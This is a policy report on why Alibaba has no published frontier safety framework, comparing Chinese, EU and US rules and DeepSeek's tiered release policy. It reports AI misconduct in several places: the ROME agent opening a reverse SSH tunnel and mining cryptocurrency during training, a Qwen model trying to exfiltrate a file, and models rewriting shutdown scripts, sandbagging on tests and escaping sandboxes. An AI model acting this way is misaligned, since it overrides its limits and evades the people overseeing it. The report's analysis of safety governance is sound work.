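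The sample also left out Alibaba's strongest models. Its largest Qwen model had 72 billion parameters, and the laboratory did not test the flagship Max line, which had existed since January 2025. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks that require tools, the best Qwen score was 33.9, compared with 61.2 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Green ratings for models this weak at acting on their own provide little evidence about Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba sells largely as an agent.

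The February 2026 edition did include a flagship, Qwen3-Max, along with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Liu and colleagues updated their assessment in five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. In the hacking exercises, the models they tested solved easy and medium problems quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering, and rarely recovered from their errors. The newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation.

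The five updated areas did not include biology and chemistry, where the laboratory had been least able to offer reassurance in 2025. The testing ended on 31 January 2026, and Alibaba has released two more flagship generations since August alone. The finding that models fail at long attacks was soon out of date, because Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack less than six months after the testing ended.

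### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

One of Alibaba's research projects shows that a model doesn't have to be near the frontier to act dangerously. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the project, describes what happened while Alibaba's researchers were using reinforcement learning to train an AI agent called ROME to carry out software tasks. ROME has 30 billion parameters, about one eightieth as many as Qwen4-Max.

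Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started the actions itself.

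In the most striking case, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts from inside the network, so it can let an outsider past a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. ROME also used some of its assigned processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them. The researchers call the behavior an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools, but they don't explain what purpose the mining served. The Future of Life Institute lists the incident as "agentic behaviors without permission" and notes that the firewall caught it, rather than the research team.

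The team responded by reviewing the whole dataset's logs and sorting the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and a lack of honesty or traceability. It then built a system to provoke such behavior by hiding traps in ordinary tasks. For instance, the system nudged an agent that was editing code toward changing protected system files as a shortcut. The traps could be in the instructions, the code the agent was working on or the tools it used. Finally, the team produced examples of the same kinds of task done safely and used them for further training.

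This was a serious response, and Alibaba deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing episode in detail. But the response mostly addressed how the agent behaves. The account of the incident does not mention tighter network controls, a condition for stopping training or a person responsible for deciding when to resume. It also doesn't give the number of violations.

A framework might not have prevented any of this, since OpenAI had one when its agents broke into Hugging Face. ROME's actions also don't show that it had reached a dangerous level of capability, because opening a tunnel is routine work for a system administrator. But they weaken the argument that a company behind the frontier can leave the hard lessons to the leaders. ROME's behavior arose during Alibaba's own training, on Alibaba's servers, and no other company could have detected it. Another worrying report about an Alibaba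 model followed in October 2026, when the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

### Can a follower afford to wait?

Waiting has advantages. By the time a follower's model reaches a given level of capability, another company has usually run a comparable model for some months. The follower can see which tests were informative, which safeguards failed and whether the feared misuse took place. It can also leave out dangers that others have dropped from their frameworks, as OpenAI dropped persuasion.

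A follower may also add less risk. If criminals can already get better help from a leading model, a weaker one doesn't change much. This argument is weaker when the follower's model is easier to misuse, as open-weight models often are. The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare, but AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had shrunk to between four and seven months.

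AISI did not include Qwen in that estimate, but if the same lag of four to seven months applied, Alibaba would have little time to prepare. It launched Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August and Qwen4-Max on 16 November, three and a half months apart, so the lag would span one or two flagship releases. In that time Alibaba would have to notice that the leaders had crossed a threshold, agree on its own version, build the tests and prepare the safeguards.

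Thresholds are also most useful when a company writes them before it needs them. Once a model exists, its developer knows exactly what it would give up under a strict threshold, and is under pressure to set one just above the model's test results. OpenAI had to apply outdated text to Astra, but its staff and critics could still compare the decision with that text.

Much of what a follower can learn from the leaders also depends on testing its own models the same way. The exploit benchmark that AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3 is public, and so are several companies' thresholds. Alibaba could adopt an existing threshold, run the tests and publish the result. If Qwen really is far below the threshold, this would be a small burden, because frameworks require few safeguards for models that don't reach their thresholds. Being behind justifies lighter safeguards than OpenAI's, but Alibaba should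 still say at what point it would strengthen them.

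## Does any law require Alibaba to publish a framework?

No law now in force clearly requires Alibaba to publish a frontier safety framework. China requires testing before launch, but mainly for illegal and offensive content. California requires large developers to publish frameworks, but Alibaba probably trained Qwen with too little computation to fall under the law. The European Union's AI Act is the most likely to apply. If Alibaba offers its newest flagship model in Europe, the Act probably requires it to assess and reduce the model's severe risks, though not necessarily to publish how it does so.

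### What China requires before a launch

China's main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), if a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

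These duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally does not need the assessment, so the measures don't give regulators a chance to halt a training run.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), gives the practical detail. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but its stated purposes include supporting registration, so a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to get a chatbot approved. Alibaba Cloud helped draft it, along with DeepSeek, Baidu and MiniMax.

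The work starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the provider checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection, then filters everything that remains.

Next, the provider tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update every month. The questions cover 31 risks in five groups:

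| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
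| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical or financial information | 20 |

At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test uses the model's original output, so a provider can't pass by filtering out bad answers afterwards.

For a separate test of refusals, the provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't pass with a model that avoids politics. The provider must also have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment after an important update.

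This regime is demanding, but a 90% pass rate makes sense only for some kinds of harm. Insults and political errors do more damage the more often they occur, so it is reasonable to measure their frequency. But one correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could be enough to cause serious harm, and a model that gave such instructions in one answer out of ten could still meet the 90% requirement.

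The Chinese test measures what a model tends to write. It also counts refusals as safe answers, so a model could do well whether or not it knew how to grow a pathogen. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do for someone determined to get help, and OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses so that refusals don't hide what the model knows.

A tester could still include questions about weapons in the bank, under national security or content prohibited by law, but the standard doesn't require any. According to Zhang and colleagues, a February 2024 draft told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The requirements in the final standard contain no such passage. So Chinese officials had considered some of the main frontier dangers by early 2024, then left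 them out of the document that companies work from.

The standard does call for extra protection for children, critical infrastructure and medical services. Alibaba's rules for Qwen users emphasize the same things. Chinese regulation may therefore explain what Alibaba has published better than it explains the lack of a frontier safety framework.

### Stronger warnings in a non-binding framework

Severe risks do appear in a different Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, published it. The document is a government-backed guide to AI risks and possible responses for everyone from developers to users. Despite its name, it is not a frontier safety framework.

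TC260 released the first version in 2024 and has revised it every year since. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, covered catastrophic risks and open-source models in more detail, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That version also added a principle on preventing loss of control, which a researcher quoted by China Daily called a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, says TC260 prepared this version under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies.

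TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive its evaluators and hide its abilities. It cites reports of models disabling shutdown scripts, deliberately performing badly when they detected a test, and breaking out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. Alibaba's ROME agent did something similar during training.

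The text also acknowledges that once a model's weights are open, users can remove or weaken its safety mechanisms and the developer can't repair every copy.

Still, TC260's framework names promoting AI innovation as the first priority. On catastrophic risk, it proposes studying guidelines that everyone could agree on. It grades risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The level of intelligence is a little like a capability threshold, but training computation is not one of the criteria. The framework is not binding, so no grade can trigger a legal duty to test a model, add safeguards or delay a launch.

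Version 3.0 may still influence companies. In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, even though it isn't mandatory. Wen also expected companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers.

The testing needed to apply such a yardstick is incomplete. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical center, as saying that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails and for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped prepare version 3.0, described an existing assessment system that combines company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If routine guardrail testing is still missing, regulators are unlikely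 to be testing whether every flagship model can help with biological weapons.

Chinese guidance can become a requirement. The 2025 standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 had published only 14 months earlier. Version 3.0 could also become a standard, but parts of it might be dropped, as the technical document's warning about weapons and self-replication was.

### The shelved AI law

A comprehensive AI law could have required more. China's cabinet, the State Council, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and legal scholars began publishing drafts. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and referred more generally to legislation for the healthy development of AI.

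The change came a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model had made China's leaders more confident about the country's AI industry. They were urging local governments to speed up AI adoption, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), though they also promised to improve AI laws. They may not have wanted to burden companies that had just caught up, but this is an inference from the timing.

Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led the writing of one expert draft, disputes that the effort has stalled. She argues that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that China is moving toward adapting many laws, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI. For example, legislators could revise the Road Traffic Safety Law to deal with assisted driving.

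That approach suits risks tied to a particular use. For example, a traffic law can cover an AI system in a car. It is harder to find an existing law for a general-purpose model that becomes able to attack computer networks and guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, because the model has those abilities before anyone chooses a use for it.

Some of the pressure for a single law has come from industry researchers. An article in *Science* with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek, cited by Zhang and colleagues, praised China's existing rules as friendly to innovation and openness but called for a consolidated law to make them clearer. One employee's co-authorship doesn't establish Alibaba's position, but it suggests that not everyone there opposes having an AI law.

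The idea is still under discussion, and an October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* again covered draft laws written by experts. An older model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and to manage them through systems set up in advance. These requirements would cover part of what a frontier safety framework does, but scholars' drafts do not bind Alibaba.

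### Can a Chinese lab comply without testing for dangerous capabilities?

SemiAnalysis, which counted published safety results for Chinese models, claims that a Chinese lab can satisfy every rule without running any dangerous-capability evaluations. This is correct for the written rules described so far, because the Interim Measures and the 2025 standard require content tests, and TC260's framework is voluntary.

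Other recent measures don't change the answer. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI risk monitoring and assessment, but AI Safety in China found no new binding obligations for developers in the revision. Emergency response guidelines published in September 2025 tell providers how to classify and handle AI security incidents, but do not explicitly address frontier risks. Newer rules cover only AI companions, and the export controls that China proposed in October 2026 concern the transfer of technology abroad.

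State-affiliated researchers do run some tests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that when the research institute CAICT tested coding models from Qwen and other developers, it looked partly at how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from a model. OpenAI asks a similar question about novices and biological weapons. But no published rule requires CAICT's approval before a model launches. CAICT has also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China.

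The main uncertainty is whether officials who handle registrations privately ask companies like Alibaba for more than the standard specifies. Neither side would normally publish such an exchange. SemiAnalysis's claim also doesn't cover what Alibaba does in practice. The company told Reuters that it had tested whether Qwen4-Max makes users better at dangerous tasks. If it did run those tests, it went beyond the written requirements.

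### A proposal to make frameworks mandatory

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, want to close this gap by using China's existing emergency management system. It has four phases: preventing and preparing for disasters, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

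A frontier safety framework would fit the first two phases, because writing thresholds and planning safeguards is preparation, and repeated testing gives early warning. Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to that of fire-resistant building codes, which prevent disasters, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses.

They would attach the new duties to the registration process. Providers already have to keep documents on their training data, data labeling and plans for monitoring the service. Under the proposal, these records would also include a frontier safety framework with several thresholds above the current model's abilities and the safeguards planned for each. Providers already have to test for the 31 risks, and would also have to test for catastrophic ones. Regulators could, for instance, require companies to run the tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has used on Qwen models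 and report the results.

The proposal does not settle who would set the thresholds. Letting developers set their own would be flexible, but a company could set them too high to have any effect. Government thresholds would be harder for companies to manipulate but slower to update. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risks of both rigid rules and underreporting by companies, and note that frameworks work best for dangers that people can foresee and measure.

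The proposal is practical because it adds to paperwork and tests that companies like Alibaba already do. But registration comes at public launch, so the new duties could miss a dangerous model used only inside the company unless regulators also changed when the duties apply. Even if China adopted the plan in full, outsiders might never see Alibaba's framework, because a document kept for the regulator need not be public.

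### California and New York

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the binding duties come from two states. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a June 2026 executive order rejected mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

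California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, is the clearest legal requirement anywhere to publish a frontier safety framework. A covered developer must explain how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, and must follow what it publishes. The risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

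SB 53's publication duty applies to a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Alibaba easily meets the revenue threshold. The definition does not exclude foreign companies or open-weight models, although California might have to show a sufficient connection to the state before it could enforce the law against a company in Hangzhou. Whether SB 53 covers Alibaba therefore depends first on how much computation it has used to train a model.

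New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zhang and colleagues describe its text as nearly identical to that of California's SB 53, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. If Alibaba falls outside SB 53 because of its training computation, it probably falls outside the RAISE Act too.

### How much computation did Qwen4-Max take?

Alibaba has not published the total number of training operations, but a standard rule of thumb puts it at roughly six for each parameter and each token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

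Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, but it activates only 71 billion of them for any one token, and only the active ones count in this calculation. The number of training tokens is undisclosed. The Qwen team trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, which is a reasonable assumption for a later flagship:

6 × 71 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about 50% above 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and less than a sixth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

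The European result is less certain than the Californian one. Qwen4-Max would fall below the EU threshold if Alibaba had trained it on fewer than about 23.5 trillion tokens, roughly a third less than it used for Qwen3. That would be surprising, since developers have generally used more data with each generation. Alibaba would have needed about 235 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

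The estimate also covers only the first stage of training. Both laws count reinforcement learning and other later training, and the EU also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. These additions make it more likely that Qwen4-Max is above the EU line. For SB 53 to apply, they would have to total about five and a half times the computation used in the original training, which seems unlikely, though outsiders can't check. Alibaba could also be training a larger model that it has not announced.

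### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering a model through an online interface or as downloadable weights counts. If Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max to European customers and the estimate is about right, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

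Alibaba would then have to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It could argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite the computation used. Otherwise, it would have to run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model equally capable or influential.

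Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, and opening them would not exempt Alibaba. The Act excuses developers of open-source models from some documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The presumption probably would not have covered the open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It has 22 billion active parameters, so the same calculation gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU level. The smaller Qwen4 models that Alibaba plans to release openly may also fall below that level.

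The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the part of EU law that most resembles a frontier safety framework. Following the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the safety chapter covers identifying, assessing, mitigating and reporting risks throughout a model's life.

Signatories must write a "Safety and Security Framework" that divides risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities the developer's models don't yet have, and the developer must estimate when they will have them. The developer must also define points during development at which it will run further tests. The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

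The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but no Chinese company. There is no public sign that Alibaba has joined since. Not signing doesn't release Alibaba from the Act. Zhang and colleagues explain that a developer that hasn't signed must show by other means that it meets the same obligations.

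Even companies that sign the Code may not have to publish much. They must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Alibaba could therefore comply with EU law by sending detailed documents to the AI Office, without publishing more than it does now.

No authority is publicly known to have acted against Alibaba under the EU or California laws, and New York's is not yet in force. The lack of EU action is only weak evidence that regulators are satisfied, because the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max three and a half months later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alibaba, 3% would be billions of euros, so it has good reason to take the EU rules seriously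 if it wants European customers for its best models.

### How much does the law explain?

The law explains why nobody has forced Alibaba to publish a framework. It explains much less well why Alibaba hasn't chosen to, since the first Western developers published theirs before any law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2023, and Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in 2026.

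Those companies did face pressure from governments. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments followed six months later. Alibaba instead signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary too. A Western developer that published no framework in 2024 might have had to explain why to officials and journalists at home, and Alibaba probably faced less of that pressure.

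The law matters more now than when the first frameworks appeared. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to withdraw its promise to pause, but a developer covered by SB 53 can no longer withdraw its whole framework without breaking the law. The legal difference between Alibaba and its American rivals is therefore growing, though it can't explain why the rivals originally published frameworks and Alibaba didn't.

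The Chinese rules described here do not forbid Alibaba to publish thresholds, and Alibaba could borrow official language from TC260's warnings about deception and loss of control. DeepSeek, which is subject to the same rules, has now published a policy on systemic risks.

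## Have other developers outside the United States published frameworks?

Yes, though few of them compete directly with Alibaba. Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi had both published frameworks by the end of 2025. DeepSeek followed on 3 December 2026 and appears to be the first Chinese developer to do so.

DeepSeek is the most useful comparison. Its headquarters are in Hangzhou, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Alibaba was founded in the same city, and both companies answer to the same national regulators. If DeepSeek can publish a framework under Chinese rules, those rules can't be what stops Alibaba from publishing one.

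### What DeepSeek's policy requires

DeepSeek published a 12-page "policy summary" in the transparency section of its website. It covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that manipulation includes large-scale persuasion and deception, and that loss of control includes models copying or improving themselves.

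DeepSeek releases models by running them on its own servers for people to use online and by publishing weights for download. Each kind of release now needs its own approval, so DeepSeek can put a model online and still withhold the weights.

According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They do this for each of the four risks. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so and one that has that tendency. This distinction is less reassuring for open weights, because someone who downloads a model can train it to behave differently.

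DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk, by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models:

| Tier | Level in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval from an ethics committee |
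| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red-line analysis assesses how close the model comes to a level of risk DeepSeek would not accept. DeepSeek rates each risk separately because a model with ordinary overall scores could still be among the most dangerous in one area.

The evaluators must also estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much the model adds to existing risk, and how much it contributes to risk that builds up over time. DeepSeek says it will not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can then pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

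An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees all this. It has a chair and two vice-chairs, and its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The people who evaluate a model must be organizationally independent of those who manage its release.

This is a frontier safety framework in the sense used for Western companies. The tiers work as capability thresholds, each with a required response.

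### Where the policy is firm and where it is loose

DeepSeek's clearest commitment is to test models without its online service's filters before releasing them openly, because those filters do not come with the downloaded weights. 刘 reports that this applies to every model intended for open release, while 程 lists it among the extra conditions for L2.

A recent evaluation suggests the filters make a large difference. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization, to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model independently, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reported.

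Testing a model with its filters removed is still less demanding than OpenAI's test, which also removes most refusals and, for open weights, calls for further training. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention neither step. If DeepSeek leaves them out, its tests will understate what a determined person could do with the weights.

A more basic weakness of the tiers is that they shift as other companies release more capable models. If another company released an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model as L1 and publish it without a red-line analysis, even if that model could guide the novice too. DeepSeek's release would often add little risk, because the novice could already download the other model, but DeepSeek's model may be cheaper to run or easier to retrain. DeepSeek's estimate of cumulative risk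 might capture that added risk, but there is no report that the estimate can move a model into a higher tier.

Moonshot has said it will publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores three points above Alibaba's flagship, Qwen4-Max, on general ability. If Kimi were also ahead in all four risk areas, Alibaba could adopt DeepSeek's tiers, classify Qwen4-Max as L1, the lowest tier, and publish its weights after a standard assessment. Alibaba might therefore give up very little by adopting a policy like DeepSeek's, though the policy also might not restrain it much.

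For L3 models, a lot depends on the safety margin, which DeepSeek assesses by expert judgment instead of numerical limits. It has not promised to publish its full analysis of the margin, according to ChinaTechNews. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether the same results show a large enough margin, and outsiders would see neither the full results nor the disagreement.

Other parts are loose in ways common among Western frameworks. DeepSeek has to "consider" a phased release for L2 models but doesn't have to carry one out. The committee invites outside experts only when it thinks they are necessary, and its members from the product and operations teams may have an interest in launching on time. It is unclear whether the chief executive can overrule the committee.

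The reported remedies also all concern release, and none sets a condition for halting training, even though Alibaba's ROME agent caused problems during training. DeepSeek does promise to protect its models and infrastructure against theft and unauthorized access.

DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card, a short public document describing the model, with every model release. The card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, list the risks it covered, summarize the results and give the reasons for the release. Alibaba gave Reuters only a general conclusion about dangerous tasks when it launched Qwen4-Max.

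DeepSeek made all of these voluntary promises only days before the latest public record on Qwen ends. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such commitments strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real evidence of whether DeepSeek keeps its promises will come when it has an L2 or L3 model that it wants to release.

### Why did DeepSeek publish?

According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek's stated reason for its AI systemic risk policy is that AI models have become much more capable, and that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced ones may already be able to cause systemic harm. The article adds that DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework. The stated reason explains why a company would want such a policy better than it explains why a company would publish one.

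DeepSeek probably published its framework partly to defend open weights, and it restates its commitment to them there. It argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model, allow users to keep their data on their own machines and give defenders tools they can adapt. A company that wants to keep publishing weights benefits from showing that it will hold back the dangerous ones. Alibaba also publishes weights, so it could make the same argument.

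European law may have been another motive for DeepSeek. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term, and DeepSeek's four risks closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice, apart from radiological and nuclear weapons. The resemblance is weak evidence, because DeepSeek has not publicly given this reason and Chinese documents discuss similar dangers. But if European law did matter to DeepSeek, it should matter to Alibaba too, since Qwen4-Max probably exceeds the EU's computation threshold.

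The timing also fits a wider change in the industry. On 18 November, OpenAI had described its own controls on training and release. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, according to 刘. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors had been announcing safety measures since October.

DeepSeek's change in December is more striking because the Future of Life Institute had graded it slightly below Alibaba on safety frameworks in July. Based on those grades, Alibaba would probably have seemed more likely to publish first.

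DeepSeek's policy shows that a Chinese company could publish a framework in December 2026, but it may not show that Alibaba could have done so earlier. Officials may have been less comfortable with the idea in 2024, or may have encouraged DeepSeek privately. Neither possibility would explain why Alibaba could not publish one now.

### A framework that Chinese developers could adopt

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Alibaba could build on. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an example for other developers to adopt. It contains the yellow and red lines that the laboratory used when it tested Qwen and other models.

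In biology, one of the red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Asking volunteers to make a pathogen would be unsafe, so the framework prescribes substitute tests. One is WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Another is LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research, such as working with laboratory protocols and DNA sequences.

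Suppose a developer runs both tests on a new model. If the scores are low, the model stays in the green zone and the developer can release it as usual. If they are high enough to suggest that the model could help with dangerous work, it has reached the yellow line, and the developer should add safeguards before going further. The developer would need evidence that the model actually makes harmful agents easier to obtain to place it in the red zone. It might then have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public.

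Multiple-choice questions support the first judgment much better than the second. A model can correctly answer questions about a laboratory procedure without being able to help a novice whose experiment keeps failing. A developer could therefore spend a long time in the yellow zone, unsure how far away the red line is.

The yellow line may also be hard for open-weight developers to accept. The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that when Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework in 2025, most of the models it tested fell firmly in the yellow zone for persuasion. That zone calls for controlled deployment, so a company that adopted the whole framework and followed it strictly might have had to stop releasing most of its open models.

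That could explain why DeepSeek adopted only part of the framework. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0. But DeepSeek decides which models need a red-line analysis by comparing them with competitors' models, whereas the original framework uses a yellow line. No company appears to have adopted the framework in full.

Concordia is involved in much of this work. It helped write the framework that DeepSeek draws on, and DeepSeek paid it to evaluate a model. Such ties could make an assessor reluctant to criticize, although Concordia published the awkward result about the shutdown script. Alibaba could also get help from Concordia, a Chinese organization with relevant experience.

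### Z.ai's unfinished promise

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Z.ai.

Z.ai has since moved closer to having a framework. In November 2026, three of its employees and five people from Concordia wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It covers open-weight models, which both Z.ai and Alibaba release. But as far as is known, Z.ai has not publicly adopted it as company policy. Helping to write a framework for the industry doesn't commit Z.ai to delaying any model.

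Z.ai's record suggests that a public promise is not enough to make a company publish a framework. Of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, eight were missing from METR's count of published policies. They included Z.ai, the French developer Mistral and another Chinese company, MiniMax, which had joined after the summit. None of the eight is known to have suffered serious consequences. Alibaba never signed the commitments, so it had even less reason to fear consequences for not publishing a framework.

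### Safety measures for one model at a time

Moonshot, Tencent and MiniMax have each recently described safety measures for a new model, as Alibaba did for Qwen4-Max. None of the three is known to have published a framework.

Moonshot acted first, saying on 24 October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Three months earlier, British and American government testers had found that the safeguards on its predecessor, Kimi K3, did not stop the model from attempting attacks. Moonshot may have been responding to that finding or to growing public concern about AI and hacking.

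Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, released Hy4 on 4 November. Reuters reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) that Tencent had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to defensive content. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), the company left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses. Tencent said its own tests found no sign that Hy4 posed a heightened hacking risk or could make harmful biological experiments much easier.

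Alibaba's announcement twelve days later was very similar, but Tencent went further by promising to publish a report on its safety tests when it releases Hy4's weights. If Tencent keeps that promise, outsiders will be able to examine its evidence when the release becomes irreversible.

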